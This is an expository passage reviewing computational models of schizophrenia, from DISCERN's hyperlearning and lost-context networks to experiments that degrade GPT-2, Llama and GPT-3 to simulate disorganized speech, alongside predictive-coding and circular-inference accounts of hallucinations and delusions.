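### Hyperlearning

Hyperlearning gives more training to a network that has already learned its task, as engineers do when they fine-tune a language model, and removes nothing from the network. The researchers first taught DISCERN its stories through thousands of repetitions at a normal learning rate, then raised the rate and ran the stories through again. This second phase stands for consolidation, the process by which a brain turns recent memories into lasting ones.

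A high learning rate does damage because the stories share connections. Suppose that a single unit should give +1 when the character is "I" and −1 when it is Tony. One of its inputs is on in both stories, a second is on only in the doctor's story, and a third is on only in the gangster's. The unit adds up its weighted inputs, and after each example every weight changes by

learning rate × error × input

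where the error is the desired output minus the actual one. In the doctor's story the unit gives 0.9, so the error is 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the correction moves this output up by 0.02. It also moves the output for the gangster's story by 0.01, because of the input they share. Neither change matters much, and over many repetitions the weights settle on values that suit both stories.

At a learning rate of 1.5, the same error moves the first output by 0.3, to 1.2, which overshoots the target. The second output moves from −1 to −0.85. A small error in one story has caused a larger error in the other, which leads to another oversized correction when the network next trains on the gangster's story. These numbers are only an illustration, and DISCERN has far more connections. The more two stories have in common, the more each one's corrections disturb the other.

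Grasemann and colleagues model excess dopamine as a raised learning rate, drawing on the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur's theory that dopamine marks experiences as important. In that theory, too much dopamine makes trivial events feel significant, so the brain learns from things it should have ignored. In the network, these are the small errors that remain after normal training. UT Austin's *Scientists Afflict Computers with Schizophrenia to Better Understand the Human Brain* (2011) describes the raised rate as an instruction to stop forgetting, which is misleading because learning too fast from one story is likely to make a network like this one lose what it learned about the others.

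The effect depended on which module received the extra training. According to IEEE Spectrum, hyperlearning in the story generator put characters into the wrong stories, while hyperlearning in the memory encoder made the network lose track of the story and jump to another. UT Austin describes one case in which DISCERN, when asked for a particular memory, produced unconnected sentences that kept switching between the first and the third person. An attractive feature of the model is that the same fault can cause different symptoms in different modules, since some patients have delusions without disorganized speech and others have both.

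### The comparison with patients

The 37 patients had schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, a related illness that also involves episodes of depression or mania. The 20 healthy volunteers matched them in age, gender and parents' education. Everyone learned three stories and tried to retell them a week later. The researchers recorded what kinds of mistakes people made, such as drifting into a different story or mixing up the characters, and combined these into a "narrative breakdown profile". They gave the damaged networks the beginning of a story to complete, built the same kind of profile from the results, and measured how well each fault's profile fitted each group's.

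All eight faults matched the healthy volunteers equally well. Healthy people also forget and muddle things over a week, and apparently any mild fault can reproduce that. But hyperlearning fitted the patients' profile significantly better than the other seven faults did.

The comparison rightly uses a whole profile of errors and tests the faults against each other, but the people learned only three stories, while DISCERN went through 28 stories thousands of times. A match therefore means that the network and the patients made a similar mix of errors, not that their tasks were equally hard.

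### Is a misplaced character a delusion?

In one of the crime stories, a terrorist named Tony drives to city hall and sets off a bomb. After hyperlearning in the story generator, DISCERN retold the story with "I" as the bomber. It also put "I" in the role of a crime boss named Vito.

Hoffman and colleagues likened such stories to delusions because they were about the self, as many delusions are, and because the network systematically confused the characters of its autobiographical stories with those of the crime stories. Grasemann's doctoral dissertation, *A computational model of language pathology in schizophrenia*, calls the result the first simulation of a speaker with schizophrenia. The Chronicle of Higher Education went further and wrote that the misplaced characters explain why some patients feel persecuted or believe they are great figures.

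Earlier work on DISCERN is a reason for caution in interpreting swapped characters. Fidelman and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to what the story generator received from memory. The characters' names went wrong first, and other words held up until the noise was considerably stronger. This is to be expected, because all the characters share a pattern and differ only in a tag. Swapping two people is the easiest mistake for DISCERN to make, so a swap alone is weak evidence about the fault behind it. The systematic swaps between "I" and the criminals are better evidence, since noise should scatter the errors more widely.

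Repeating the same false story is also weak evidence of hyperlearning. Fidelman and colleagues found that if an undamaged network assigned the wrong person to a role while reading, and the mistake wasn't corrected before the memory formed, it told the story wrongly every time afterwards.

More importantly, a delusion has to survive contrary evidence, and DISCERN can't be tested for this. Nobody can tell it that it was nowhere near city hall and see whether its story changes. It also doesn't become afraid of the police or offer reasons for what it did. In DISCERN, "I" is one more character who can fill a role. The network has produced a false autobiographical memory, which in some respects is closer to confabulation than to delusion. A delusion might start from such a memory, but the model doesn't include whatever makes a person believe and defend it.

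This also weakens the link to Kapur's theory. Kapur treats a delusion as an attempt to explain why everything has begun to feel so significant. DISCERN has no such explanatory step, and its false stories come directly from mixed-up memories. If the hyperlearning account of delusions is right, Kapur may be right about dopamine but wrong about how it leads to delusions.

### How strong is the case for hyperlearning?

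Hoffman acknowledged the usual complaint about such models, telling IEEE Spectrum that with enough parameters a model can do almost anything, but he argued that a result nobody had planned is much more convincing. His argument is reasonable here, because the team had predicted in writing that lost connections, the mechanism Hoffman had studied for two decades, would best reproduce the patients' retellings, and then reported that another fault did so better.

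But hyperlearning's flexibility is still a problem, even though the result was surprising. Hyperlearning has at least three settings: how far to raise the learning rate, how long to continue the extra training, and which module to apply it to. Cutting the weakest connections needs only a threshold and a choice of module. The extra settings may have let hyperlearning fit chance features of this particular group of patients. To rule this out, researchers would need to fix the settings and then predict the errors of new patients.

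The order of the work may also have favoured hyperlearning. The researchers tried seven faults without producing the kind of language they wanted, and Grasemann added extra training to try to get it. *Virtual Schizophrenia* (Oppenheimer, 2009) reported that the network broke down much as people do, two years before the comparison of all eight faults was published. By then hyperlearning was the team's favourite. They may well have treated the other faults fairly, but a group with no stake in the outcome might have spent more time looking for settings at which those faults did well.

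The best-fitting fault's lead over the runners-up may be statistically significant, meaning unlikely to be due to chance, but still narrow. Modellers can run a simulated network as often as they like, which makes small differences between faults easier to detect. If only some patients derail, the profile of the whole group may also not describe any individual patient well.

The researchers were more cautious than some of the headlines. Hoffman told UT Austin that the next step was to keep comparing the network with patients. If that went well, he hoped to test new treatments on the damaged network first. Grasemann and colleagues note that other findings link psychosis to abnormal responses to prediction error. But several theories of psychosis use those findings, so they don't favour hyperlearning in particular. As of 2026, the evidence for hyperlearning still comes mainly from the simulation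 that suggested it.

A direct test between hyperlearning and a working memory fault would not be very difficult. Hyperlearning damages memories as they consolidate, so if it is the fault, patients should retell a story fairly well a few minutes after hearing it, then begin to swap characters over the following days, mostly between similar stories. If the fault lies in working memory, patients should lose track of the story straight away, and having recently heard a similar one should matter much less.

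## Does disorganized speech come from noise or from lost context?

A patient whose speech wanders may be choosing words too randomly, or may have lost track of the conversation's topic. Either fault could turn an answer about breakfast into one about statistics. Researchers first developed the lost-context explanation using small neural networks in the early 1990s. They later used language models to produce each fault separately and compare the resulting text.

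### Lower gain in the units that hold context

In *Context, Cortex, and Dopamine*, Cohen and Servan-Schreiber (1992) set out to explain why patients with schizophrenia often do normally on short-term memory tests but badly when they have to use what they remember to choose a response. They called the information that guides a response "context". It can be an instruction, the previous item in a series or the topic of a sentence, so the term is broader here than the text available to a language model.

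Holding context in this sense seems to depend on the prefrontal cortex and its supply of dopamine. Monkeys that lost the dopamine supply to this region did as badly on a task with a delay as monkeys that lost the region itself, and they recovered almost completely on drugs that imitate or replace dopamine. Cohen and Servan-Schreiber assumed that dopamine makes neurons respond more strongly to input of either kind, excitatory or inhibitory, without changing how much they fire at rest. In a network, that is the job of the gain, which multiplies a unit's input before it passes through the curve that sets its activity. With a bias of 0, lowering the gain from 1.0 to 0.6 has this effect:

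| Gain | Activity at input +2 | Activity at input −2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

The units that depend on this one therefore get a weaker signal, which random disturbances can more easily swamp.

Cohen and Servan-Schreiber built a network for each of three tasks and gave each network a group of units that held the context. They lowered the gain to 0.6 only in that group.

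The first task was the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that may spell another colour. The network had one pathway for reading words and one for naming colours. It got more practice at reading, as people do, so it needed input from a set of instruction units to ignore the word. With low gain in those units, it became slower at everything, and slowest when word and ink conflicted. Patients show the same pattern. Averaged over three studies, they took 0.11 seconds longer per item than healthy people to read words, 0.19 seconds longer to name plain colours and 0.43 seconds longer to name the ink colour when it conflicted with the word.

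A general slowdown might also do the most harm in the hardest condition. To test this, Cohen and Servan-Schreiber slowed every unit in the network until its reading times matched the patients'. The slowed network showed no extra delay in the conflict condition. Hoffman and Dobscha's grid lacked this kind of comparison with another fault of similar severity.

In the second task, people watch a series of letters and respond whenever one repeats. Healthy people miss about 17% of the repeats and raise false alarms on about 5% of trials. The undamaged network made no mistakes, so the researchers added enough noise to lower its performance to roughly the level of healthy people. Lowering the gain in the units that stored the previous letter then raised misses to 44.9% and false alarms to 8.9%, close to the figures for patients.

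The third task used ambiguous words. A participant might read "you can't keep chickens", then "without a PEN" on a fresh screen, and then choose between a writing implement, a fenced enclosure and a kind of truck. Patients with schizophrenia chose the writing implement more often than other patients did, but only when the clause about chickens came first rather than last. The network showed the same pattern. All its units were slightly noisy. At normal gain, the signal for the farming topic was strong enough to last until the network received the word PEN. At low gain, the signal started out weak, and the noise that built up before PEN was enough to erase it.

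In this model, patients lose context partly because of noise. But a simpler noise theory, in which patients pick more randomly among all the possible answers, fits the results badly. It predicts more wrong answers of every kind, yet neither the patients nor the low-gain network chose unrelated meanings unusually often.

The same gain of 0.6 worked in all three tasks, so Cohen and Servan-Schreiber could not adjust the size of the fault to suit each set of results. They concede, however, that other changes to the context units, such as removing some or making their activity fade faster, might have had similar effects. They chose gain because they linked it to dopamine, and that link was the weakest part of the argument. Most of the evidence that dopamine strengthens responses came from the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and the results from prefrontal cortex were mixed. The simulations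 are therefore stronger evidence for a fault in holding context than for a shortage of dopamine.

*Cognition and control in schizophrenia*, a later version of the theory, proposed a different fault, in which dopamine activity is too noisy and disrupts the gate that lets information into prefrontal cortex. In this version, noise in the dopamine system causes the loss of context in prefrontal cortex.

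### Temperature as gain at the output

In a language model, the simplest way to add noise to word choice is to raise the temperature. The model gives each possible next token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its score / T) / sum of e^(score / T) over all tokens

T is the temperature. Suppose that only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

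| Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The ranking stays the same, but the program now picks the least suitable token about twice as often.

Dividing the scores by the temperature T is arithmetically the same as multiplying them by a gain of 1/T. With only two candidate tokens, the formula for their probabilities reduces to the curve that sets a unit's activity. If one token scores 2 points higher than the other, its probability is 0.88 at a temperature of 1 and 0.77 at a temperature of 1.67, which corresponds to a gain of 0.6.

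However, the two changes happen in different places. Cohen and Servan-Schreiber lowered the gain in the units that held the context, so the rest of the network worked normally but received a weak signal about the topic. Temperature acts at the last step, when the program draws the next token. The scores still reflect all of the preceding text, but the draw is more random. After the first few words the difference is less clear, because every odd token the program picks becomes part of the context for the next one.

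### Two faults in GPT-2

In *Theory-Driven Analysis of Natural Language Processing Measures of Thought Disorder*, Fradkin, Nour and Dolan (2023) produced the two faults separately in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They raised the temperature to make word choice noisy, and they imitated lost context by shortening the memory span, the number of preceding words the model could use. They suggest that noisy word choice could result from lost synaptic connections, and a short memory span from underactive NMDA receptors. Rolls's theory of shallow basins also starts from underactive NMDA receptors.

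GPT-2 is now outdated, and its successors stay coherent over far longer texts. The method still applies, because experimenters can change the same two settings in any language model that exposes them. Even GPT-2 was a large advance over DISCERN, whose stories used only 159 different words.

The researchers gave GPT-2 six openings, such as "Most people start the day by", and had it continue each for 200 tokens. For each opening they generated 200 texts at temperatures between 1 and 5 with the full memory span, and another 200 with spans between 3 and 200 at a temperature of 1. To help keep the text realistic, they also excluded the least likely words and had the program look three tokens ahead before each choice.

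The undamaged model wrote about work, family and free time. At a raised temperature, it described a day that began with reading old books, then moved on to ancestors, the universe and a "second body" that people can use to learn. With a short memory span, it described a day that began with a trip to the bathroom, then moved on to a fear of being alone, the speaker's age and a need for change, before "It's a great way to get a good night's sleep." Most sentences in this last text are ordinary, and neighbouring ones often share a phrase, but together they don't form a coherent whole.

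Two of the researchers, who had clinical experience with psychosis, rated 249 of the texts without knowing which fault had produced them. Both faults increased derailment and tangentiality. Tangentiality rose much more consistently with a shorter memory span (a correlation of 0.68) than with a higher temperature (0.37).

The automatic measures separated the faults better. They rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words or sentences as points in a space, with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of distance compares the directions of two points from the origin, and is 0 if the directions are the same and 1 if they are at right angles. Fradkin and colleagues measured derailment by the distance between neighbouring words or sentences, and tangentiality by how fast successive sentences moved away from the opening.

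| Measure | Higher temperature | Shorter memory span |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between neighbouring words | Rises | Falls |
| Distance between neighbouring sentences | Rises | Falls at first, then rises at very short spans |
| Speed of drift from the opening | Tends to fall | Rises, except at very short spans |

The opposite effects on word distance make sense. A model that can use only the last few words picks a next word closely related to them, whereas a high temperature makes less closely related words more likely.

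The effect on sentences reversed as the span got shorter. With a span of 11 to 20 words, the model could use little besides the previous sentence, and it stayed closer to that sentence than the undamaged model did. With 3 to 10 words, it lost most of the previous sentence too, and the distance increased. Two patients with the same fault could therefore differ from healthy people in opposite directions if one were more severely ill, and a group average might show no difference.

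Drift appeared mainly from the fourth sentence on, about 50 words after the opening. High temperature did not increase drift because the first sentence was already so far from the opening that later ones could move little further away. The claim that only lost context produces tangentiality is therefore true of this automatic measure, but the clinicians found some tangentiality under both faults. The same patterns might help diagnose a deployed chatbot whose temperature or context has gone wrong.

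### How much context do patients use?

In the 1960s the psychologist Kurt Salzinger asked people to guess words deleted from a transcript of normal speech. Patients with schizophrenia did as well as healthy people when both groups saw only the two or three words around the gap. Seeing more of the text helped the healthy people but not the patients. Healthy people also guessed missing words more easily in short extracts of patients' speech than in long ones, which suggests that the patients' words depended little on what they had said much earlier.

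Language models can do this kind of guessing on a much larger scale. In *GPT-3 reveals selective insensitivity to global vs. local linguistic context*, Sharpe, Mackinley and colleagues (2024) recorded 60 people in a first episode of psychosis and 35 healthy people describing three pictures for a minute each. Almost all of the patients had taken little or no antipsychotic medication. The researchers then used GPT-3, a successor to GPT-2, to calculate how probable each content word was, given from 1 to 50 of the words before it.

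Longer context made everyone's words easier to predict, but it helped less with the patients' words. With 46 to 50 words of context, the patients' words were clearly less predictable than the healthy group's. With 1 to 5 words, the difference was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The groups did not differ when GPT-3's context came from an unrelated description, so the patients weren't simply using rarer words. Differences in general cognitive ability did not explain the result either.

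Among the patients, speech that a rater had judged more disorganized was less predictable from long context, but about equally predictable from short context. Poverty of speech showed no such pattern, and the link with disorganization remained after controlling for overall symptom severity.

Noise in word choice could explain part of this, but is unlikely to explain all of it. When a speaker occasionally says a random word, predictability drops most in long contexts, because an ordinary word would have been easiest to predict there. But a random word should also fit badly with the few words just before it, and disorganized patients showed practically no deficit at that range. Running text from a high-temperature model through the same analysis would show how large a short-range deficit to expect from noise.

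Lost context could itself have more than one cause. Sharpe and colleagues point out that patients might have an unstable idea of the topic, or a stable one that they fail to update. GPT-3's probabilities don't show which is the cause.

*Bigger But Not Better* (2025) gives a better idea of the range over which speech breaks down. It calculates perplexity in sliding windows of 8 to 128 tokens. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a language model would have to choose among at each point. The 64-token window tracked clinicians' ratings of derailment best, with a correlation of up to 0.486, while the perplexity of a whole transcript hardly tracked derailment in patients' audio diaries. A window of 64 tokens holds about three or four sentences, which is about the distance at which GPT-2 with a short memory span began to drift. Small language models detected thought disorder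 better than large ones.

The distances in meaning between words also favour the lost-context explanation. Many studies have found that the words in patients' connected speech are, on average, closer in meaning than those in healthy people's speech, whereas noise should make them further apart. *Navegando por el espacio semantico* ("Navigating the semantic space", 2024) reports the same pattern that a short memory span produced in GPT-2. Patients' speech covered a smaller range of meaning than healthy people's when the embeddings gave each word one fixed meaning, but a wider range when the embeddings took account of the surrounding text.

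### Noise and cuts inside the model

Changing a language model's temperature or memory span leaves its internals intact. *Language models reveal and simulate psychosis-associated disruptions to semantic foraging* describes a study that alters the internals themselves. The researchers first analysed the life stories of 93 people with schizophrenia and related disorders, treating each story as a search that stays with a cluster of related topics for a while and then jumps to another. People with more severe positive symptoms, such as hallucinations and delusions, made longer jumps. Those with more severe negative symptoms, such as apathy and withdrawal, jumped more often, and those with more cognitive problems jumped less often and less far.

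The researchers then had Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, generate life stories while they disturbed its activity. In some runs they added random noise at a chosen layer. In others they steered the model in directions that represented how particular symptoms influenced the patients' stories. Depending on the layer, these changes reproduced several of the patients' patterns.

The steering results are weak evidence about causes because the directions already contained the effects the researchers wanted to reproduce. The noise results are better evidence because nobody fitted the noise to the patients, although trying many layers increases the chance that one of them will match. Noise and lost context also look less like competing explanations, since noise in the middle of a model can blur its representation of the topic before it reaches the output, as noise weakened the topic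 of farming in Cohen and Servan-Schreiber's network. It may be more useful to ask where the noise enters. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) also explores this question, for aphasia, by adding noise to a model's weights one layer at a time.

Naoe, Harada and colleagues (2024) compared pruning with raising the temperature in *大規模言語モデルへの刈り込みによる精神疾患の思考障害シミュレーション* ("Simulating thought disorder in psychiatric illness by pruning a large language model"). They used a Japanese version of Llama 2 with 32 layers and removed 0.5% or 3% of the whole model's weights from a single block of five layers. The 3% cut removed nearly a fifth of the block's weights. In other runs, they left the weights alone and raised the temperature to 1.25 or 1.5. Two psychiatrists rated the results from 0 (no symptom) to 2 (severe) without knowing which condition they came from.

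Pruning the middle layers and raising the temperature to 1.5 both produced tangential and incoherent text that never reached its point. Perseveration, the repetition of a word, phrase or topic, was rated 1.67 after pruning in the middle layers and 1.42 after pruning in earlier ones, but stayed at 0 at both raised temperatures. It would therefore be useful for telling the two faults apart. The GPT-2 experiment could not have revealed this difference because its rules discouraged repetition.

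However, the pruning damaged the network too broadly for it to be a good model of thought disorder. The network also substituted wrong words and sounds, as people with aphasia do. After the heavier cut in layers 14 to 18, its average score on simple factual questions, such as the capital of Japan, fell from 1.00 to 0.40. Naoe and colleagues note that thought disorder and aphasia rarely occur together in people. They suspect that the deeper layers may be a better place to look for thought disorder alone, since pruning there caused fewer language errors.

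The experiment is also only loosely linked to synaptic pruning, because the program removed whole units with small weights, whereas the theory concerns lost connections. That difference was crucial in Hoffman and McGlashan's speech network, where deleting connections produced words in silence but deleting units did not. The experiment does show that temperature settings mean little outside their own set-up. This model became incoherent at a temperature of 1.5, while GPT-2, with its extra restrictions, produced usable text at higher settings.

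### What the coherence measures miss

Much of the evidence for either account depends on automatic measures of coherence, and some of these are poor. One common method represents a sentence by averaging the fixed embeddings of its words. In GPT-2's texts, this method wrongly showed neighbouring sentences becoming more similar as higher temperature made word choice more random. Higher temperature also made sentences longer, and averaging many unrelated words cancels out their differences, so sentences tend to look alike. Embeddings that take account of context gave the expected result. Naoe and colleagues used averaged word embeddings to measure drift from the opening, so their psychiatrists' ratings are more reliable evidence.

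Even a better measure may pick up very little in mildly ill patients. *A Computational Approach to Analyzing Disrupted Language in Schizophrenia* (Premananth and Espy-Wilson, 2025) analysed interviews with 39 people, whose symptoms, where present, were mostly mild to moderate. Average coherence between neighbouring sentences was 0.27 in the patients and 0.28 in the healthy group. The average surprisal of a sentence, which measures how improbable its words were, was 50.98 in the patients and 50.45 in the healthy group. The study added up the surprisal of every word in a sentence, so even that small difference could reflect sentence length.

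The distance between meanings also can't show whether a listener would know who "he" is, or whether a statement makes sense. *Three dimensions of speech coherence in people with early psychosis* therefore combines distance and perplexity with measures of how speakers refer to people and things. The paper describes such results as associations that do not explain what causes the speech.

Averages also discard the order of events. In *Altered temporal scaling of semantic similarity fluctuations in psychosis*, Moreno Ancalmo, Topal and colleagues (2026) tracked how the similarity between neighbouring words changed over time in recordings from Switzerland, Germany and Turkey. If these fluctuations were random, earlier similarity would not help predict current similarity. In all three datasets, the patients' fluctuations were more persistent than those of healthy people, with longer stretches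 of both closely and loosely related words.

This counts against the idea that patients simply pick words at random. But it doesn't clearly support a short memory either, since a short memory should weaken the influence of earlier speech. The analysis also required at least 101 words without interruption, which excluded half of the Swiss patients, possibly including some of the most unwell.

### Newer evidence for looser associations

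The best recent evidence for noise comes from tasks that need almost no context. In *Latent mechanisms of language disorganization relate to specific dimensions of psychopathology*, Fradkin, Adams and colleagues (2024) showed colours to 1,000 people recruited online and asked for the first association that came to mind. People who described themselves as eccentric in speech and behaviour gave more unusual answers, such as "pillow" rather than "sky" for pale blue.

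People could give unusual answers because their associations are looser, or because they have the usual associations but fail to hold back the odd ones. The researchers used reaction times to separate these possibilities, because rejecting a first thought and finding another takes time. Looser associations explained the results better. In a follow-up, the researchers hurried 401 participants so that they had little time to filter their answers, and the eccentric participants still gave more unusual ones.

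Lost context can't explain the link between eccentricity and looseness of association, because there was no conversation to lose track of. But the link was weak, with a correlation of about 0.12, and the participants were members of the public who filled in questionnaires. Patients with severe thought disorder may have a different problem.

*Dissociable computational markers of semantic search and verbal retrieval drive*, a preprint from May 2026, analyses how German speakers across the psychosis spectrum listed words from a category, such as animals. One parameter in its model sets how strongly each word depends on the one before; at low values, the choice of words is almost random. This dependence was weaker in people with more severe psychosis. In the first sample of 120 people, it was also weaker in those with more positive symptoms. However, the clinical finding that held up in a second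 sample of 249 people was that those with more negative symptoms had less drive to keep producing words, which is a separate parameter.

Lost context therefore explains more of the evidence from connected speech, especially the drift across several sentences and the unusually close relations between words. Some people do seem to have looser associations when they produce single words, but the link with disorganized speech in patients is not yet well established. One patient could easily have both lost context and looser associations, and their opposite effects on word distance would then partly cancel out.

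Researchers could distinguish noise from lost context by finding the temperature and memory span that best reproduce each patient's transcript. If lost context is the main fault, the best-fitting span should shorten as a patient's speech becomes more disorganized, while the temperature stays near normal. The GPT-2 researchers proposed this kind of fitting in 2023, but said it would first need more efficient methods.

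## Are hallucinations and delusions errors in weighing expectation against evidence?

A memory network can settle into a pattern without any input, but that doesn't explain why a person would mistake the pattern for something real. Another family of models starts from how a healthy brain works out what is real. Sensory signals are noisy and often ambiguous, so the brain has to combine them with what it already expects, called the prior. On this view, hallucinations and delusions come from ordinary inference in which either the prior or the evidence gets too much weight.

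### Priors and precision

How much each source should count depends on its precision, which is how reliable the brain takes it to be. Mathematically, precision is 1 divided by the variance, so a vague expectation has low precision and a definite one has high precision. If the uncertainty in both sources follows a bell curve, the best estimate is

estimate = (P × prior + S × evidence) / (P + S)

where P is the precision of the prior and S that of the evidence. Suppose a woman expects a sound with a loudness of 10, and her ears report 0. If P is 1 and S is 4, the estimate is 2, which is close to silence. If P is 16, the estimate is 8, and she hears something that isn't there.

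The arithmetic is sound in both cases. The error is in the value of P, which the brain also has to estimate. *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* (Adams, Stephan and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a car whose temperature warning light is too sensitive. A garage finds no fault, but the light keeps flashing, so the driver begins to suspect the garage and then the guide that recommended it. His suspicions make sense if the light is reliable, but they look slightly paranoid to someone who has never seen it flash.

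### The wrong precision in a predictive hierarchy

Adams and colleagues build their models on predictive coding. Each level of a network predicts the activity of the level below, which sends back the prediction error. The network multiplies this error by the error's precision, then uses the result to correct the upper level. They suggest that precision in the brain corresponds to the gain of the cells that signal errors. This gain depends on NMDA receptors and dopamine. Disturbances in the same chemistry have different effects in Rolls's theory of shallow basins and Cohen and Servan-Schreiber's theory of lost context.

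In one simulation, the network receives artificial birdsong. Its upper level represents the slow structure of the song and its lower level the separate chirps. The researchers left out the last three chirps and compared three settings, which they give as logarithms of the precision:

| Upper level | Senses | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | Produced a large error at the first missing chirp, and a brief illusory chirp at the right moment |
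| 2 | 2 | Missed a chirp that was really there, and reacted less to the omission |
| 2 | −2 | Lost track of the song, and went on producing a false one after the real one had ended |

The second row represents persistently weak priors. When every sound is somewhat unexpected, a real irregularity stands out less. Consistent with this, the brains of patients with schizophrenia respond unusually weakly to an odd sound in a regular series. The third row represents an attempt to compensate. Giving sensory input less weight reduces the excess prediction errors, but then nothing corrects the network's own predictions.

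Adams and colleagues think this last state resembles the hallucinations of organic brain disease more than those of schizophrenia. They prefer to explain hearing voices as a failure to discount self-produced sensations such as inner speech, which is close to Feinberg's explanation.

They modelled that failure with touch. When healthy people try to reproduce a force they have just felt, they press too hard, because the brain dampens sensations caused by their own movements. Patients with schizophrenia are more accurate. When the researchers largely removed this dampening from the model, it stopped moving, which they compare to catatonia. Raising the precision of the upper levels restored movement, and the model then judged forces as accurately as patients do. But it also inferred an outside force pushing against its own. This is a more persuasive account of a delusion than DISCERN's misplaced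 characters, because the false belief explains sensations the model could not otherwise explain, and the same settings also reproduce patients' greater accuracy.

### Evidence that comes back as an echo

*Circular inferences in schizophrenia* (Jardri and Denève, 2013) proposes that the brain counts the same information more than once. Signals travel both up and down the brain's hierarchy, so a signal can return to its source. Inhibition normally cancels these returning signals. If it is too weak, the brain can mistake its own expectation for a new observation, and an observation for independent prior knowledge. Similarly, a man might tell a friend a rumour, hear it from her a week later and take it as confirmation.

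The effect is easiest to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and independent pieces of information simply add up. Suppose someone thinks he may have heard his name. His prior contributes 0.5 and the sound contributes 1.0:

| What the brain counts | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
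| Prior and evidence once each | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Prior once, evidence three times | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Prior three times, evidence once | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Both three times | 4.5 | 0.99 |

In the last row he has gone from fairly confident to almost certain without hearing anything new. Jardri and Denève use this amplification to explain both false perceptions and "unshakable" beliefs about unrelated events. It also works on very weak evidence. A hint worth only 0.1 should leave his confidence at 0.52, but raises it to 0.95 if it goes round 30 times.

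Counting a measurement three times has the same effect as tripling its precision. For quantities such as loudness or position, an experiment may therefore be unable to distinguish repeated counting of the same evidence from an overestimate of its precision. Tasks that require a choice between two possibilities have a better chance of distinguishing them, and the main human test of the theory uses such a task.

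### A robot with noise between its levels

Yamashita and Tani (2012), in *Spontaneous Prediction Error Generation in Schizophrenia*, put a fault into a network that controlled a humanoid robot. The robot had to move a block up and down three times if the block was on its left, and backward and forward three times if the block was on its right. It then returned to its starting position and began again. An experimenter switched the block between the two sides without warning.

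A recurrent network predicted the robot's next joint angles and the block's next position, and the robot moved to the predicted angles. Thirty fast units handled the details of movement, while ten slow ones tracked the order of actions. Two more units represented the robot's current task, which the researchers call its intention. When the block moved, the predictions failed, and the program adjusted these two units to reduce the error. This switched the robot to the other task.

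After training, Yamashita and Tani added random values to the weights between the fast and slow units. With mild noise, the robot behaved normally, but prediction errors inside the network occasionally rose with no cause in the surroundings, and the process for reducing them sometimes changed the intention units. With noise three times as strong, the robot froze in one posture or kept repeating the same action. The network had settled into a fixed state or a cycle, much as Hoffman's grid could settle into a parasitic attractor.

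The researchers compare the hidden errors to delusional mood, a feeling that something is wrong which often precedes psychosis. They compare the unexplained changes of intention to the sense that an outside force controls one's actions, and the freezing and repetition to severe chronic illness. The model is attractive because one fault causes hidden trouble at one strength and visible trouble at another. But nobody can ask the robot whether anything feels wrong, so the comparisons for the mild fault depend entirely on interpretation.

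Yamashita and Tani used noise because it was a simple way to disturb the connection, and they didn't compare it with other faults. *Aberrant sense of agency induced by delayed prediction signals in schizophrenia* reports such a comparison in a later recurrent network. Patients feel too much control over some events and too little over others. Delaying the network's predictions reproduced both errors, whereas random noise, delayed inputs and delayed outputs did not. The task was different, so the result doesn't refute the robot model, but it is a reason to doubt that noise explains the disturbed sense of control.

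### Hearing tones that nobody played

*Pavlovian conditioning–induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors* (Powers, Mathys and Corlett, 2017) tested the idea of strong priors in people by teaching participants to expect a sound. Each trial showed a checkerboard, often with a faint tone hidden in noise. Participants pressed a button to report whether they had heard the tone, and held it down longer if they were more confident. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, the tone became quieter and was more often absent. Reporting a tone when none had played counted as a conditioned hallucination.

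The main strength of the design was that its participants separated hearing voices from having a psychotic illness. Fifteen people had a psychotic illness and heard voices, and 14 had a similar illness without voices. Another 15 heard voices every day but had no diagnosed illness, and 15 had neither. All four groups sometimes reported tones that had not been played, but both groups of voice-hearers did so more often and with more confidence. The groups had detected ordinary faint tones about equally well, so the voice-hearers were not simply worse at the task.

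Brain scans provide some evidence that the voice-hearers weren't just readier to say yes, since parts of the auditory cortex that respond to tones were more active when people reported an absent tone than when they correctly reported none. Powers and colleagues also fitted a model with a parameter for the weight of the prior relative to the evidence. This weight was higher in voice-hearers, whether or not they were ill. Illness was instead associated with being slow to recognize that the link between checkerboard and tone was changing, so one setting probably doesn't explain both hallucinations and everything else in psychosis.

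A later paper, *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations*, reports stronger conditioned hallucinations in people at high clinical risk of psychosis. Kafadar, Fisher and colleagues (2022), in *Conditioned Hallucinations and Prior Overweighting Are State-Sensitive Markers of Hallucination Susceptibility*, conclude that the effect varies with a person's current state, so it may be a poor guide to lifelong vulnerability.

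### Guessing where a fish came from

*Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia* (Jardri, Duverne and colleagues, 2017) tested circular inference with a reasoning task. 25 patients and 25 healthy people judged which of two lakes a red fish had come from. They first saw two baskets for a second, and the baskets' relative size gave the prior by showing which lake the fisher preferred. Two lakes with different proportions of red and black fish then replaced the baskets and stayed in view as the evidence. Each participant did this 240 times, marking their confidence on a scale from certainty about the left lake to certainty about the right one.

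Suppose the baskets favour the right lake by 6 to 4, and 70% of the fish there are red, against 30% in the left lake. If a red fish is caught, the odds that it came from the right lake are 1.5 × 2.33, or 3.5 to 1, so an ideal reasoner would be 78% confident that it did. Someone who distrusts the baskets or the fish should be less confident. But when the lakes differed only slightly, patients were often far more confident than complete trust in both sources could justify. A few with extreme results chose one end of the scale or the other at random when the fish gave no information.

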